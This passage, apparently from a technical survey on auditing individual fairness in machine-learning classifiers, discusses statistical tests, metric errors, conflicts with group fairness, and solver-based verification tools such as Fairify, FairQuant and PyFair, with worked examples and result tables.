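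The projection network is trained on data with the sensitive subspace removed. Reductions is a group-fairness method, used here to try to equalise error rates between groups. SenSR is the training method that Yurochkin and colleagues built around their metric. The gap by sex in the table is the average of the differences in true positive and false positive rates.

| Network | Lower bound, loss ratio | Splits that failed | Lower bound, error ratio | Balanced accuracy | Gap by sex |
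|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 2.26 | 81.7% | 0.151 |
| Projection | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 1.80 | 82.5% | 0.147 |
| Reductions | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 3.28 | 80.0% | 0.001 |
| SenSR | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 1.08 | 76.5% | 0.074 |

The ordinary network's violations are large by either measure. Even at the lower bound on its error ratio, moving people to similar positions more than doubled its errors.

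SenSR's success is less surprising because the test measures almost exactly what SenSR optimises. SenSR trains a network to resist this kind of attack under a metric built in the same way as the test's. The SenSR network had the lowest balanced accuracy, about five percentage points below the ordinary network.

### What the tests can miss

A model can pass because it is fair or because the sample is too small to reveal a violation. In the example above, the model that passed with 200 records had an average ratio of 1.40, well over the tolerance. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) contrasts an optimist, who assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who assumes the reverse. Both tests in this section use the optimist's assumption. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop separate procedures for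 limiting false accusations and for reducing missed violations, although their procedures concern groups rather than individuals.

A cautious auditor would require the upper bound on the average ratio to be below 1.25. With 500 records and a standard deviation of 1.5, an average ratio of 1.10 passes because its upper bound is 1.21, but an average of 1.20 fails because its upper bound is 1.31. Reporting both the lower and upper bounds lets readers distinguish a fair result from an inconclusive one.

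Even the upper bound can be too low when violations are rare but severe. Suppose moving a record multiplies the loss by 201 for one person in 500 and has no effect on anyone else. The true average ratio is 1.40, but a sample of 200 records has a 67 percent chance of including none of the affected people, and both bounds would then equal 1.

The test can also miss an unfair model if the attack is too short. In experiments with different numbers of steps, SenSR passed at every length, but the unfair networks failed only when the attack ran long enough. Maity and colleagues prove that a longer attack doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, and they recommend running it for as long as computing resources allow. A tester can plot the statistic against the number of steps and distrust a pass if the statistic is still rising.

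Their simulation shows how much unfairness a short attack can miss. They generated 400 people with two features, in two groups whose centres are 3 apart in the first feature. The metric ignores that feature, so a fair logistic regression should give it a coefficient of zero. The test accepted coefficients up to about 1.5. Between the group centres, a coefficient of 1.4 changes the log-odds by 4.2, enough to raise a probability from 0.11 to 0.89. But with the published step sizes, the attack could move a record by at most about 0.55 in that feature, too little to bring it near the other group.

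The averages can also hide harm to a minority. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups and does not set a limit on how much one person's loss may rise. Maity and colleagues describe 5/4 as a limit for an individual but apply it to the average ratio. If the loss stays the same for 95 percent of people and rises to six times its original value for the other 5 percent, the average ratio is exactly 1.25 and the model passes.

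Loss ratios also exaggerate small changes in confident predictions. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This loss grows 5.1-fold when p falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but only 1.8-fold when p falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The second change is five times as large in total variation, and it reverses the decision at a cut-off of 0.5.

Both tests keep the recorded outcome fixed, so it affects which violations they count, although the Lipschitz condition doesn't depend on outcomes. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman who repaid an earlier loan but would approve an identical man. Changing her sex makes the prediction right, so the loss falls and her record adds nothing to Xue and colleagues' statistic. The test can still detect the violation if the sample includes similar men who repaid, because changing their sex makes a right prediction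 wrong. But if the bank's records wrongly list those men as defaulters, the model's predictions for them already count as wrong, and the test detects nothing.

Biased labels can inflate the result as well as hide violations. A tester who uses the COMPAS metric can avoid this by replacing each recorded outcome with the model's own decision. Every original prediction then counts as correct, so every change of decision counts as a failure. If the plain regression's wrong predictions changed as often as its right ones, about 9 percent of records would fail this version of the test, compared with the 6 percent in the table.

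### When the metric is wrong

Maity and colleagues repeated their simulation with a faulty metric, in which the ignored direction was 5° or 10° away from the correct one. The test began to reject models with a large coefficient on the second feature, in which people may legitimately differ. It still classed models with a coefficient of zero on the first feature as fair.

A rough calculation shows how the same error in the metric can cause false alarms and hide real violations. For a logistic regression, the test depends mainly on the coefficient along the direction the metric ignores. With a 10° error, this is 0.98 times the first coefficient plus 0.17 times the second. A model with coefficients of 1.2 and 4 passes under the correct metric, because 1.2 is below the threshold of 1.5, but fails under the faulty one, where its combined coefficient is 1.9. A model with coefficients of −2 and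 4 should fail, but it passes under the faulty metric because its combined coefficient is only −1.3.

The projection network on Adult may be a practical example. Maity and colleagues removed a sensitive subspace estimated from the training data, then tested the network with a subspace estimated from the audit data. If the two estimates had been identical, changes that the metric counts as zero distance could not have affected the network's output. The network failed the test in nine of ten splits, and a likely reason is that the estimates differed.

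Maity and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a faulty metric can change a record's loss ratio. The limit is proportional to

√δ_d · e^{LT},

where δ_d measures the error in the metric, T here is the duration of the attack, and L measures how quickly the attack's direction can change from place to place. The limit shrinks to zero as the metric improves, but it grows exponentially with the duration. The longer attacks that find more violations therefore have a weaker guarantee.

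On the Adult dataset, the guarantee has no practical value. The attack took 500 steps of 0.01, so its duration was 5. The penalty on distance was 50, which makes L about 100, so e^{5L} is about e^{500}, a number with 218 digits. The guarantee describes the worst case, and the simulated rotations are better evidence of what usually happens.

Xue and colleagues have a similar result for their statistic, with a limit of LηD²/√ε. Here L is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, D is the largest distance between any two people, η is the error in the moving costs as a share of D², and ε is the budget. If L and D are both 1, η is 1 percent and ε is 0.01, the limit is 0.10, equal to the highest value the statistic can take for a model that meets the condition. The result assumes that distances are finite and that the loss changes gradually, so it doesn't cover their COMPAS experiment.

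Other evidence on faulty metrics is mixed. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), classifiers trained to be fair under an estimated metric were also fair under the true one. But the true metric was a randomly generated Mahalanobis distance, the form that the method estimates, and real judgements of similarity may not take that form.

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several standard distances in two simulations. The choice of distance made little difference to measured individual fairness in hiring, but in fraud detection Bray–Curtis gave a clearly different result from the others. Because a result can depend on the metric, a tester should repeat the test with any other metric that a critic could reasonably propose.

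### When group fairness makes individual fairness worse

On COMPAS, reweighting cut the gap between the groups' rates from 26 to 6 percentage points but raised Xue and colleagues' statistic from 0.06 to 0.15. The reweighted regression had a large coefficient on race. It narrowed the gap by treating people of different races differently, which is always a violation under Xue and colleagues' metric.

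On Adult, Reductions nearly eliminated the gap by sex and raised the lower bound on the loss ratio from 3.68 to 5.71, but both bounds had standard deviations above 2 across splits. The rise in the error ratio from 2.26 to 3.28 is clearer evidence because its standard deviations were only about 0.35.

The conflict did not appear when Maity and colleagues ran their test on COMPAS. Reductions lowered the loss-ratio bound from 2.39 to 1.76, although the model still failed the test in every split. SenSR passed in every split but left the gap by race at 0.237, compared with 0.260 for the ordinary network.

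*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews other work with similar findings, including a proof that, under common conditions, individual and group fairness are compatible only in trivial cases. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhou in which a method for equalising group rates reduced individual fairness on the Adult dataset.

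How much group fairness conflicts with individual fairness depends on the data and the metric. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) derives conditions under which the most accurate predictions that satisfy statistical parity also meet a Lipschitz condition. When they don't, it proposes relaxing the parity requirement and checking the Lipschitz condition again.

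Careful design can also remove part of the conflict. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* equalises error rates between Black and White loan applicants using approval chances that rise smoothly with credit score. Two applicants of the same race with nearly equal scores therefore have nearly equal chances of approval. Those chances still depend on race, so the approval rule would fail a test that compares applicants across races.

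### Later tests of individual fairness

Some later methods do not need a metric. *fAux* (Castiglione, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains an auxiliary model to predict the protected attribute from the other features. For each record, it compares the auxiliary model's gradient with that of the model under test. If the two gradients point the same way, the changes that make someone look more like a member of one group also change the decision.

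The most reliable version of the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the tested model's gradient and the auxiliary gradient. If the auxiliary gradient is (0.6, 0.8), a model with gradient (0.3, 0.4) scores 1, and one with gradient (0.4, −0.3) scores 0. A model with gradient (0.003, 0.004) also scores 1, even though its output barely changes, so a tester should also check the size of the gradient.

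Castiglione and colleagues compared methods on eight synthetic datasets with known bias. They used average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks every unfairly treated record above every fairly treated one. This version of fAux scored between 0.82 and 1.00, while the gradient-flow attack of Maity and colleagues scored between 0.40 and 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours fAux, because the synthetic data follow the definition of unfairness that fAux is based on. fAux also became unreliable when the bias was weak or the auxiliary model inaccurate. It gives each record a score, but the tester must choose a threshold. Unlike Maity and colleagues' full test, it does not control false alarms.

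Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, estimate how often a model gives different labels to a random person and a random neighbour of that person. Their method needs only black-box access and doesn't use recorded outcomes, so bias in those outcomes can't distort the estimate. It breaks the model into simple patterns of features and estimates the weights of the important ones. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, so making an estimate five times as precise takes about five times as many queries, compared with 25 times as many for simple random sampling. Because the method averages over neighbours instead of searching for the worst one, it can miss rare violations.

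Other tests check one person at a time. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives the example of a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 whom a bank's model rejects. A causal model estimates that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The test compares the decisions for women similar to her with those for men similar to this hypothetical man, and computes a confidence interval for the difference.

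The method found more cases of discrimination than an older version that compares a woman with men on her own salary. But the result depends on the causal model, for which Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that no ground truth exists. *Peer-induced Fairness* (2024) similarly uses a z-test to check whether a model treats one person like comparable people outside the protected group. Running such a test at the 5 percent level on 1,000 people who were treated fairly should produce about 50 false alarms.

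*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a model while it is in use. After each decision, the monitor searches for earlier applicants within a set distance of the current one and raises an alarm if any of them got a different result. This finds violations among real applicants but does not estimate violations among people who have yet to apply.

Theoretical computer scientists have studied a related problem without reference to fairness. For a function of n features with k possible values each, *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a test that never rejects a Lipschitz function. It detects functions that are far from Lipschitz with a number of queries proportional to (n log k)/ε, where ε is the share of the function's values that would have to change to make it Lipschitz. With 14 features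 of ten values each, there are 100 trillion possible inputs, but n log₂ k is about 47. The test measures distance by adding up the differences in every feature, so it would need adapting to work with a metric that ignores some features.

### Similar-looking tests of group fairness

Many recent statistical tests of fairness concern groups, even when they use the same mathematics. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* also measures how far the data would have to move, but the goal is to make the groups' average predictions or errors equal, and no record may move from one protected group to another. Xue and colleagues' COMPAS test, by contrast, allows only moves between races and sexes.

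Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, cite both Xue and colleagues and Maity and colleagues as earlier work on confidence intervals. They criticise bootstrap audits as slow on large datasets and offer a faster alternative, but their method compares a group's average result with a target, so it can't replace a test based on a similarity metric. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* tests statistical parity in small subgroups and leaves tests of individual fairness to future work.

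## Proving that no violating pair exists

Sampling and search can find violating pairs, but when they find none, some may still exist among the untested rows. Verification covers the whole domain, meaning every record that the tester allows as an input, and can either produce a violating pair or prove that none exists. It usually needs white-box access because the proof works from the model's weights or trees.

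For the attribute-change test, the question is whether there are unprotected features x and two settings s and s′ of the protected attributes such that

f(x, s) ≠ f(x, s′),

where f is the model's decision. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, add two variations. One lets each unprotected feature differ by up to a tolerance ε, such as five years of age, so a model that passes it also passes the basic version. The other limits the question to a target group, such as salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

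Existing programs can prove that a neural network is robust, meaning that small changes to one given record never change the decision. Fairness is harder to prove because neither member of the pair is given in advance. Widening the neighbourhood around one record to the whole domain does not work, because a robustness verifier would then have to prove that everyone gets the same decision, which is false for any useful model. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, instead joined two copies of a network and gave the result to α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier. It found violating pairs in seconds but stopped at the first one, so it could not show how much of the domain was affected.

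### Writing a network as linear constraints

FairQuant's authors illustrate the problem with a tiny hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score x₁ from 1 to 5, sex x₂ (0 for women, 1 for men) and years of experience x₃ from 0 to 5. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1.2x₃)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.4x₃)

o = 0.2h₁ − h₂.

An applicant gets the job if o is above zero. The hidden units are ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. There are only 30 combinations of score and experience, so all of them are easy to check, and the decision depends on sex in six. For example, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, o is 0.12 for a woman, who gets the job, and −0.48 for a man, who is rejected.

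For larger networks, a solver searches for such a pair without trying every row. The tester gives the solver two copies of the network that share x₁ and x₃, with x₂ set to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and asks for values that lead to different decisions.

The solver works with linear constraints, and max(0, z) is not linear. Akash and colleagues therefore split each unit's input z into a positive part h and a negative part r, and add a variable b that can only be 0 or 1:

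z = h − r, with h ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0.

If b is 0, r must be zero. If b is 1, h must be zero. The limits on z turn these two rules into linear constraints. The input to h₂ always lies between −1.0 and 2.5, so the rules become

h ≤ 2.5(1 − b) and r ≤ 1.0b.

For the woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience, z is 1.0. Setting b to 0 gives r = 0 and h = 1.0, which is the correct output. Setting b to 1 would give h = 0 and r = −1.0, but r can't be negative. For a woman with a score of 5 and no experience, z is −1.0, so b must be 1 and h is 0.

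The input to h₁ is never below 2, so that unit needs no binary variable. This leaves one binary variable in each copy, which gives four combinations, each an ordinary linear problem. If a network has 100 units that can switch on and off, the two copies have 200 binary variables and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most of these in large batches, but verification still slows down quickly as the number of combinations grows.

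Fairify uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions. Akash and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which maximises the gap between the pair's outputs. If the maximum gap is within the tolerance, the network is fair.

### What an auditor can conclude from each answer

If the solver returns a pair, the auditor can run both records through the real model. Two queries are enough to confirm the violation, even if the solver has bugs.

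If the solver reports that no violating pair exists, the auditor can conclude that the encoded network has no violation in the stated domain. If it runs out of time, any part of the domain it has not decided may still contain a violation, so *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* reports its own unfinished runs as inconclusive.

A proof also depends on an accurate encoding. In exact arithmetic, the hiring network's output for a man with a score of 1 and no experience is exactly zero, so he is rejected and the matching woman is hired. Standard double-precision arithmetic rounds 0.7 − 0.2 to slightly less than 0.5, which makes his output about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the computer hires him. Fairify's query would miss this pair with either arithmetic, because it looks for one output above zero and one below.

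The domain also needs a rule that exactly one of the one-hot columns for each feature equals 1. Without this rule, the domain is too large. A proof still covers every real applicant, but the solver may return a pair that includes an impossible one, such as an applicant with two occupations. A domain that is too small is more dangerous, because the proof doesn't cover people outside it. Biswas and Rajan take their domain's limits from the training data, such as 1 to 100 for weekly working hours.

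### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating pair is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every network would also solve 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether all the logical clauses in a list, such as "a or b or not c", can be true at once.

A short construction shows the connection. Give the table one yes-or-no column for each variable and the network one ReLU unit for each clause. The unit for "a or b or not c" is max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the protected attribute s is 0 or 1, let the output be

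o = s − ½ − (sum of the clause units).

The output is always negative when s = 0, and when s = 1 it is positive only if every clause is true. The network therefore has a violating pair exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

If P and NP are different, which is still an open question, no method can determine whether a violating pair exists for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. This doesn't imply that the time must grow exponentially, or that any particular network is hard to check. For example, a network of any size passes if it gives its protected columns zero weight, and looking at those weights is enough to show this.

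Anyone can confirm a violating pair by querying the model on its two inputs, but no known method produces a short proof of fairness for every fair network. An outsider may therefore have to trust the solver's result that no pair exists or repeat the computation.

### Linear models and decision trees

In a linear model, a given change to the protected attributes shifts every applicant's score by the same amount. A violation exists only if that shift moves some applicant's score across the cut-off. John and colleagues built verifiers for linear classifiers and for kernel classifiers, which score a record by its similarity to training records. These verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they never certify an unfair model but may fail to certify a fair one.

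A single decision tree is also easy to verify. Each leaf covers a box of records, defined by a range for each feature. If two leaves give different decisions and their boxes overlap in every unprotected feature, the tree has a violating pair. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, which form 496 pairs. A forest is harder to verify because each record reaches one leaf in every tree, so 13 such trees have up to 32¹³, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, combinations of leaves.

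Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, look for the parts of the domain where a forest is certainly fair. Their method works in three steps:

1. Analyse the forest to find a set of boxes that together contain every violation, and possibly some fair records too.
2. Look for single conditions, such as "age above 60", that exclude all these boxes. Each one is a proved rule, because the forest treats everyone who meets it fairly.
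3. Combine the remaining conditions into longer rules and repeat.

The search can take exponential time, but the tester can stop it early and keep the rules already proved. Calzavara and colleagues stopped after six rounds when they tested forests of 5 to 13 trees with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows the share of records that no rule covered, which is an upper limit on the share that fail.

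| Dataset | Real test records | Random records |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3% to 1.4% | 11% to 35% |
| Health insurance claims | 0.8% to 2.0% | 3% to 26% |

Except on German Credit, the proofs of fairness covered almost all the real people in the test data, even where they left out a third of the random records. On German Credit, they did not cover 23 to 42 percent of real records, but that dataset's codes for sex are unreliable. These forests are small compared with many in practical use, which have a hundred trees or more.

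### Fairify: smaller boxes and smaller networks

Fairify makes neural networks easier to verify by dividing the domain into boxes and simplifying the network within each one:

1. Divide the range of each feature into pieces and combine the pieces into boxes. With the published settings, this gives 201 boxes for German Credit, 510 for Bank Marketing and about 16,000 for Adult.
2. In each box, calculate the limits of every hidden unit from the limits of the layer before. Remove any unit that always outputs zero.
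3. Have the solver check the remaining units one at a time, and remove any others that it proves inactive.
4. Give the solver two copies of the smaller network and up to 100 seconds.
5. If it runs out of time, also remove units that stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated records and appear safe to drop, then try again.

The first three steps do not change any decision. Step 5 might, so a proof that relies on it applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest replacing the original network with the reduced one. Each box has its own reduced network, so the owner would have to deploy a collection of them.

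In tests on 25 networks with 10 to 318 units, with a limit of 30 minutes for each network, Fairify found violations in 19, left six undecided and proved none fair. Without the simplification, the solver settled only one of the 25, even with a limit of 30 hours.

The number of units was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. In the largest network, trained on Bank Marketing, Fairify removed about 91 percent of the units in a typical box and found a violation. In an Adult network with only 40 units, it removed 11 percent and could not determine whether any of the nine boxes it tried contained a violation.

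Even when the whole network fails, a developer can use the results for individual boxes to narrow the search for violations. In one German Credit network with 24 units, Fairify proved 199 of the 201 boxes fair and found violations in the other two.

### FairQuant: how much of the domain is fair

FairQuant calculates limits on the output instead of solving exactly. For each box, it calculates one range of outputs for women and another for men. If both ranges lie on the same side of zero, nobody's decision in the box depends on sex. If they lie on opposite sides, everybody's decision depends on it. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box in two and repeats the calculation for each half.

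In the hiring example, the first output ranges are −0.20 to 2.64 for women and −0.80 to 2.37 for men. Both include zero, so they don't determine the decision for either group. FairQuant then splits the domain by interview score. For men with a score of 4 or 5, h₁ is between 8.5 and 16.5 and h₂ is between 0 and 1.9. Simple interval arithmetic combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ to get a minimum output of 0.2 × 8.5 − 1.9 = −0.2, so the box remains undecided.

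No applicant can have both values, because the lowest h₁ requires no experience and the highest h₂ requires five years. FairQuant avoids much of this error by storing each unit's limits as formulas in the inputs. Its range is 1.0 to 2.36 for these men and 1.49 to 2.65 for the women. Everyone in the box therefore gets the job, which proves 12 of the 30 pairs fair. Another split proves that the six pairs with a score of 3 are also fair.

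At this point, at least 60 percent of the pairs are certainly fair, so the causal discrimination score is at most 40 percent. The true score is 20 percent, and further splits would bring the upper limit closer to it. Unlike a confidence interval from random sampling, this limit cannot miss the true score by chance.

The method stops splitting very small boxes and leaves them undecided. With a maximum depth of 20 splits, for example, the smallest box covers about a millionth of the domain. After a certain depth, FairQuant also tries up to ten random pairs in each box and stops splitting the box if one of them is a violation. It then counts the whole box as undecided, although most of the people in it may be treated fairly.

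Kim and colleagues report that FairQuant often finishes in seconds on networks where Fairify certifies little or nothing in 30 minutes. FairQuant's percentages give every record in the domain equal weight, as a score from random rows does, unless the tester weights each box by how many applicants fall in it.

### PyFair and a comparison on the same networks

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* presents PyFair, an extension of a tool called PyCT. PyCT runs the network on a real record and notes whether each ReLU unit is active. It then reverses one of these conditions, uses a solver to find a protected attribute value that satisfies the changed set of conditions, and checks whether the decision changes. PyFair applies this method to two joined copies of the network, so the unprotected features can vary too. If it explores every possible path without finding a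 violating pair, it has proved the network fair.

The table shows the number of Fairify's benchmark networks in which each tool reported a violation. HyFair is the MILP tool by Akash and colleagues.

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Fairify | PyCT | HyFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| German Credit, sex | 5 | 4 | 3 | Not tested |

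The comparison is uneven because HyFair could change sex, race and age together in Adult, which makes violations easier to find, and PyCT ran for up to 17 hours on a single network, while Fairify had 30 minutes. Together, the tools found violations in 24 of the 25 networks. The remaining one, a German Credit network with 138 units, is undecided, and none of these tools has proved any of the 25 fair.

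Covering the domain systematically can find violations that PyCT misses. On the German Credit network with violations in two of its 201 boxes, PyCT started from 1,500 records, ran for over 14 hours and found none.

Two networks in the Bank Marketing row show why an auditor should check a certificate. Akash and colleagues report certifying both as fair, but Fairify found violations in both, including when Akash and colleagues ran it, and so did PyCT. HyFair counts only score gaps above 0.05, which may explain the disagreement, since a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 could pass despite opposite decisions. Another possible cause is the published formula, which compares the largest output of each copy. If a network has one output per class, outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same maximum, so the formula would miss a complete reversal. The solver may also have reached its 100-second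 limit, and the researchers may have counted this as a proof.

PyFair's developers tested whether it can prove fairness by setting every weight on age to zero in the five German Credit networks. PyFair proved two of them fair within the 30-minute limit. The network with 24 units took 40 seconds, and the one with 23 units took 1,798 seconds. PyFair did not finish analyzing the other three, which have 64 to 138 units. One can see from the weights alone that all five networks ignore age, so the experiment mainly measures how long exhaustive exploration takes.

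### Proofs for a learned metric

To detect proxies in a model without protected columns, a verifier needs a similarity metric that gives those proxies less weight. Benussi and colleagues encode the metric and the network together in the MILP. Solving it gives the largest difference in scores between any two people within distance ε, and the network is fair if that difference is at most δ. An auditor can stop this "anytime" method early and still have a valid, though looser, upper bound on the difference.

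The earlier sensitive subspace with direction (0.6, 0.8) shows how a metric becomes a constraint. If two people differ by Δ₁ in the first feature and Δ₂ in the second, their distance is |0.8Δ₁ − 0.6Δ₂|. Keeping this below ε takes two linear constraints:

−ε ≤ 0.8Δ₁ − 0.6Δ₂ ≤ ε.

The solver can then compare people who differ only along the ignored direction.

With more features, the distance usually involves squares, which a linear program can't represent exactly. One solution is to enclose the curved region of similar people in a slightly larger one with flat sides. A proof that the larger region contains no violating pair also covers the smaller one, but the auditor has to check that any pair found is within ε.

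### Training a network to be provably fair

Most trained networks have violations, so several researchers have tried to enforce fairness during training. Zhang and Sun (*Correct-By-Construction*, 2025) start from a network that Fairify has proved fair and try to keep it fair while training it. Fairify certified their untrained networks for six datasets in 2 to 38 minutes each. On a trained Adult network of similar design, Fairify took 178 minutes to process 21 of the 16,000 boxes, and at that rate it would need about three months to finish.

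The untrained networks are easy to certify partly because they hardly distinguish between people. The one for the Adult dataset was 75.4 percent accurate, about what a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone.

During training, Zhang and Sun randomly replace some people's protected attributes with other values. They choose the probability of replacement so that the attribute's effects on each update should cancel out. The table compares the accuracy of their networks with that of networks trained in the ordinary way and networks trained with Benussi and colleagues' method, which limits the change in scores.

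| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary | Zhang and Sun | Benussi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 83.3% | 83.2% | 78.2% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 89.0% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| COMPAS, race | 72.5% | 67.8% | 56.0% |
| Law school, sex | 84.4% | 84.4% | 75.7% |

Zhang and Sun's networks lost an average of 0.7 percentage points across nine tests, mostly on COMPAS. Changing the protected attribute never altered these networks' decisions on the test records, but it altered 74 percent of the ordinary law school network's decisions.

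The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its main theorem shows only that a network remains fair in expectation after an update, averaged over random replacements. The proof also assumes that each update is small enough for a linear approximation. Small errors could add up over thousands of updates, so an auditor should still verify the finished network.

A much simpler way to get the same property from any network is to enter the same value for sex for every applicant. Changing an applicant's sex then can't affect the decision. Zhang and Sun do not compare their method with this or with a network trained without the sex column. Either would be a natural baseline, because a model whose decisions never depend on sex doesn't need it as an input.

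### Repairing a network with a proof

When a network trained on the Adult dataset was retrained on pairs from ADF or EIDIG, the failure rate among sampled records fell from 9.3 percent to between 1.0 and 2.6 percent, but PyFair still found a violation in every retrained network.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a repair tool with a limited proof. ProF takes 100 training records and groups each one with all the variants that differ from it only in the protected attribute. It first adjusts the network's earlier layers so that the members of each group produce similar internal values. It then uses a MILP to find the smallest change to the last layer that guarantees every member of a group the same decision.

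The proof covers only those 100 records and the people similar to them. ProF succeeded on all of them in every test, in an average of 18 seconds. Across nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the failure rate among all the dataset's records fell from 10.6 to 0.4 percent, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

Some repaired networks were still clearly unfair. For race in Adult, 1.5 percent of records, or more than 700 people, failed after the repair. One search tool found 74 percent as many violations in that network as it had before the repair. ProF can also allow small differences in an unprotected feature, such as an hour of work a week. In six such tests, it reduced the share of failing records from 6.7 to 0.5 percent.

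### When a proof is worth its price

An auditor should search for violating pairs before attempting a proof, because one confirmed pair rules out a proof for the whole domain. Proof is most practical for linear models, small forests and networks with a few dozen units. It also makes more sense for a model that its owner rarely updates, because a proof applies to one set of weights and every retraining requires a new proof.

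For the basic attribute-change test, removing the protected column is usually easier than proving that the model ignores it. Proof is more valuable when the model has a legitimate reason to use the attribute in some cases, or when the test also allows other features to differ, because deleting the protected column does not address those differences.

A partial proof may be enough. If a lender can prove that a model is fair for all applicants above a certain income, the lender can let the model decide those cases and examine the rest in other ways.

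A proof over a domain that includes impossible people is stronger than the auditor needs, since it covers them as well as real people. If the proof fails, the failure may be irrelevant if every violating pair includes an impossible person. The auditor can then add rules to exclude such records and run the solver again. Each rule also narrows the proof, however, and if a rule excludes rare but real people, the proof no longer covers them.

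Restricting a proof to realistic records does not help if it compares the wrong pairs. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a network on the Adult dataset without sex or race as inputs. A verifier could easily prove that changing either attribute never affects the network's decisions, because the network does not receive them, but changing "husband" to "wife" sometimes changed the decision.

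## What passing or failing shows about fairness

A model can treat people unfairly even when it is proven to have no violating pairs. A college that rejected every applicant would pass, because no two applicants would get different outcomes. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses this case to argue that similar treatment is not sufficient for fairness. Applicants who would have done well at the college can rightly complain, even though it rejected everyone else too.

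In another of Fleisher's cases, developers make a reoffending score meet the condition and then raise every defendant's score by the same large amount. The gaps between defendants stay the same, so the score still passes under total variation. It might fail under the log-ratio distance, but only by accident. Scores of 0.70 and 0.75 are 0.18 apart on that measure, and raising both by 0.20 puts them 0.69 apart.

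One reply is that these decisions are wrong but not unfair. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, treat fairness as a comparison between people. If a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction from another, that may show only that the first university made a mistake. The charge of unfairness is more convincing if the first university admitted a friend from the same school who had lower grades.

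Fleisher considers a similar reply and rejects it, partly because a definition of fairness that permits plainly wrong decisions is less useful for making models more ethical. Whether such decisions can be called fair matters little to a tester, because on either view a pass does not show that anyone got the outcome they deserved.

Fleisher recommends using group measures alongside individual ones, but many group measures would miss these cases too. A college that rejects everyone has the same admission rate and the same error rates for every group. Comparing the scores with actual outcomes is a better check. If only 40 percent of defendants with a score of 0.60 reoffend, the score overstates their risk. This check needs reliable outcome data, which arrest records may not provide, and a college that rejects everyone never learns which applicants would have succeeded.

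Repairing a model until it passes can also leave people worse off. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people in which only one gets a good outcome. If a bank approves one of 100 similar applicants, each of the other 99 can complain that someone like them was approved. The bank can remove all 99 complaints by refusing that applicant too. Reports of a successful repair should therefore give the approval rates before and after it.

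### Failing for a defensible reason

A model can fail because it corrects for a disadvantage that the metric ignores. Fleisher describes a university that adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to preparation. A suitable metric for this university would count a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a White applicant with 1400.

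Suppose the original metric sets the distance between two applicants at 0.001 per point of difference in their SAT scores, and an adjusted metric first adds 150 points to each Black applicant's score. Models A and B both give a White applicant a 0.60 chance of admission with 1400 points and a 0.45 chance with 1250. Model A gives a Black applicant with 1250 points a 0.60 chance, and model B gives the same applicant a 0.45 chance.

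| Pair | Original distance | Adjusted distance | Outcome gap, model A | Outcome gap, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicant with 1250, White applicant with 1250 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Black applicant with 1250, White applicant with 1400 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Under the original metric, model A fails on the first pair and model B passes. The adjusted metric reverses the results, with model B failing on the second pair. Which model passes depends entirely on whether 1250 points represent the same ability in both groups.

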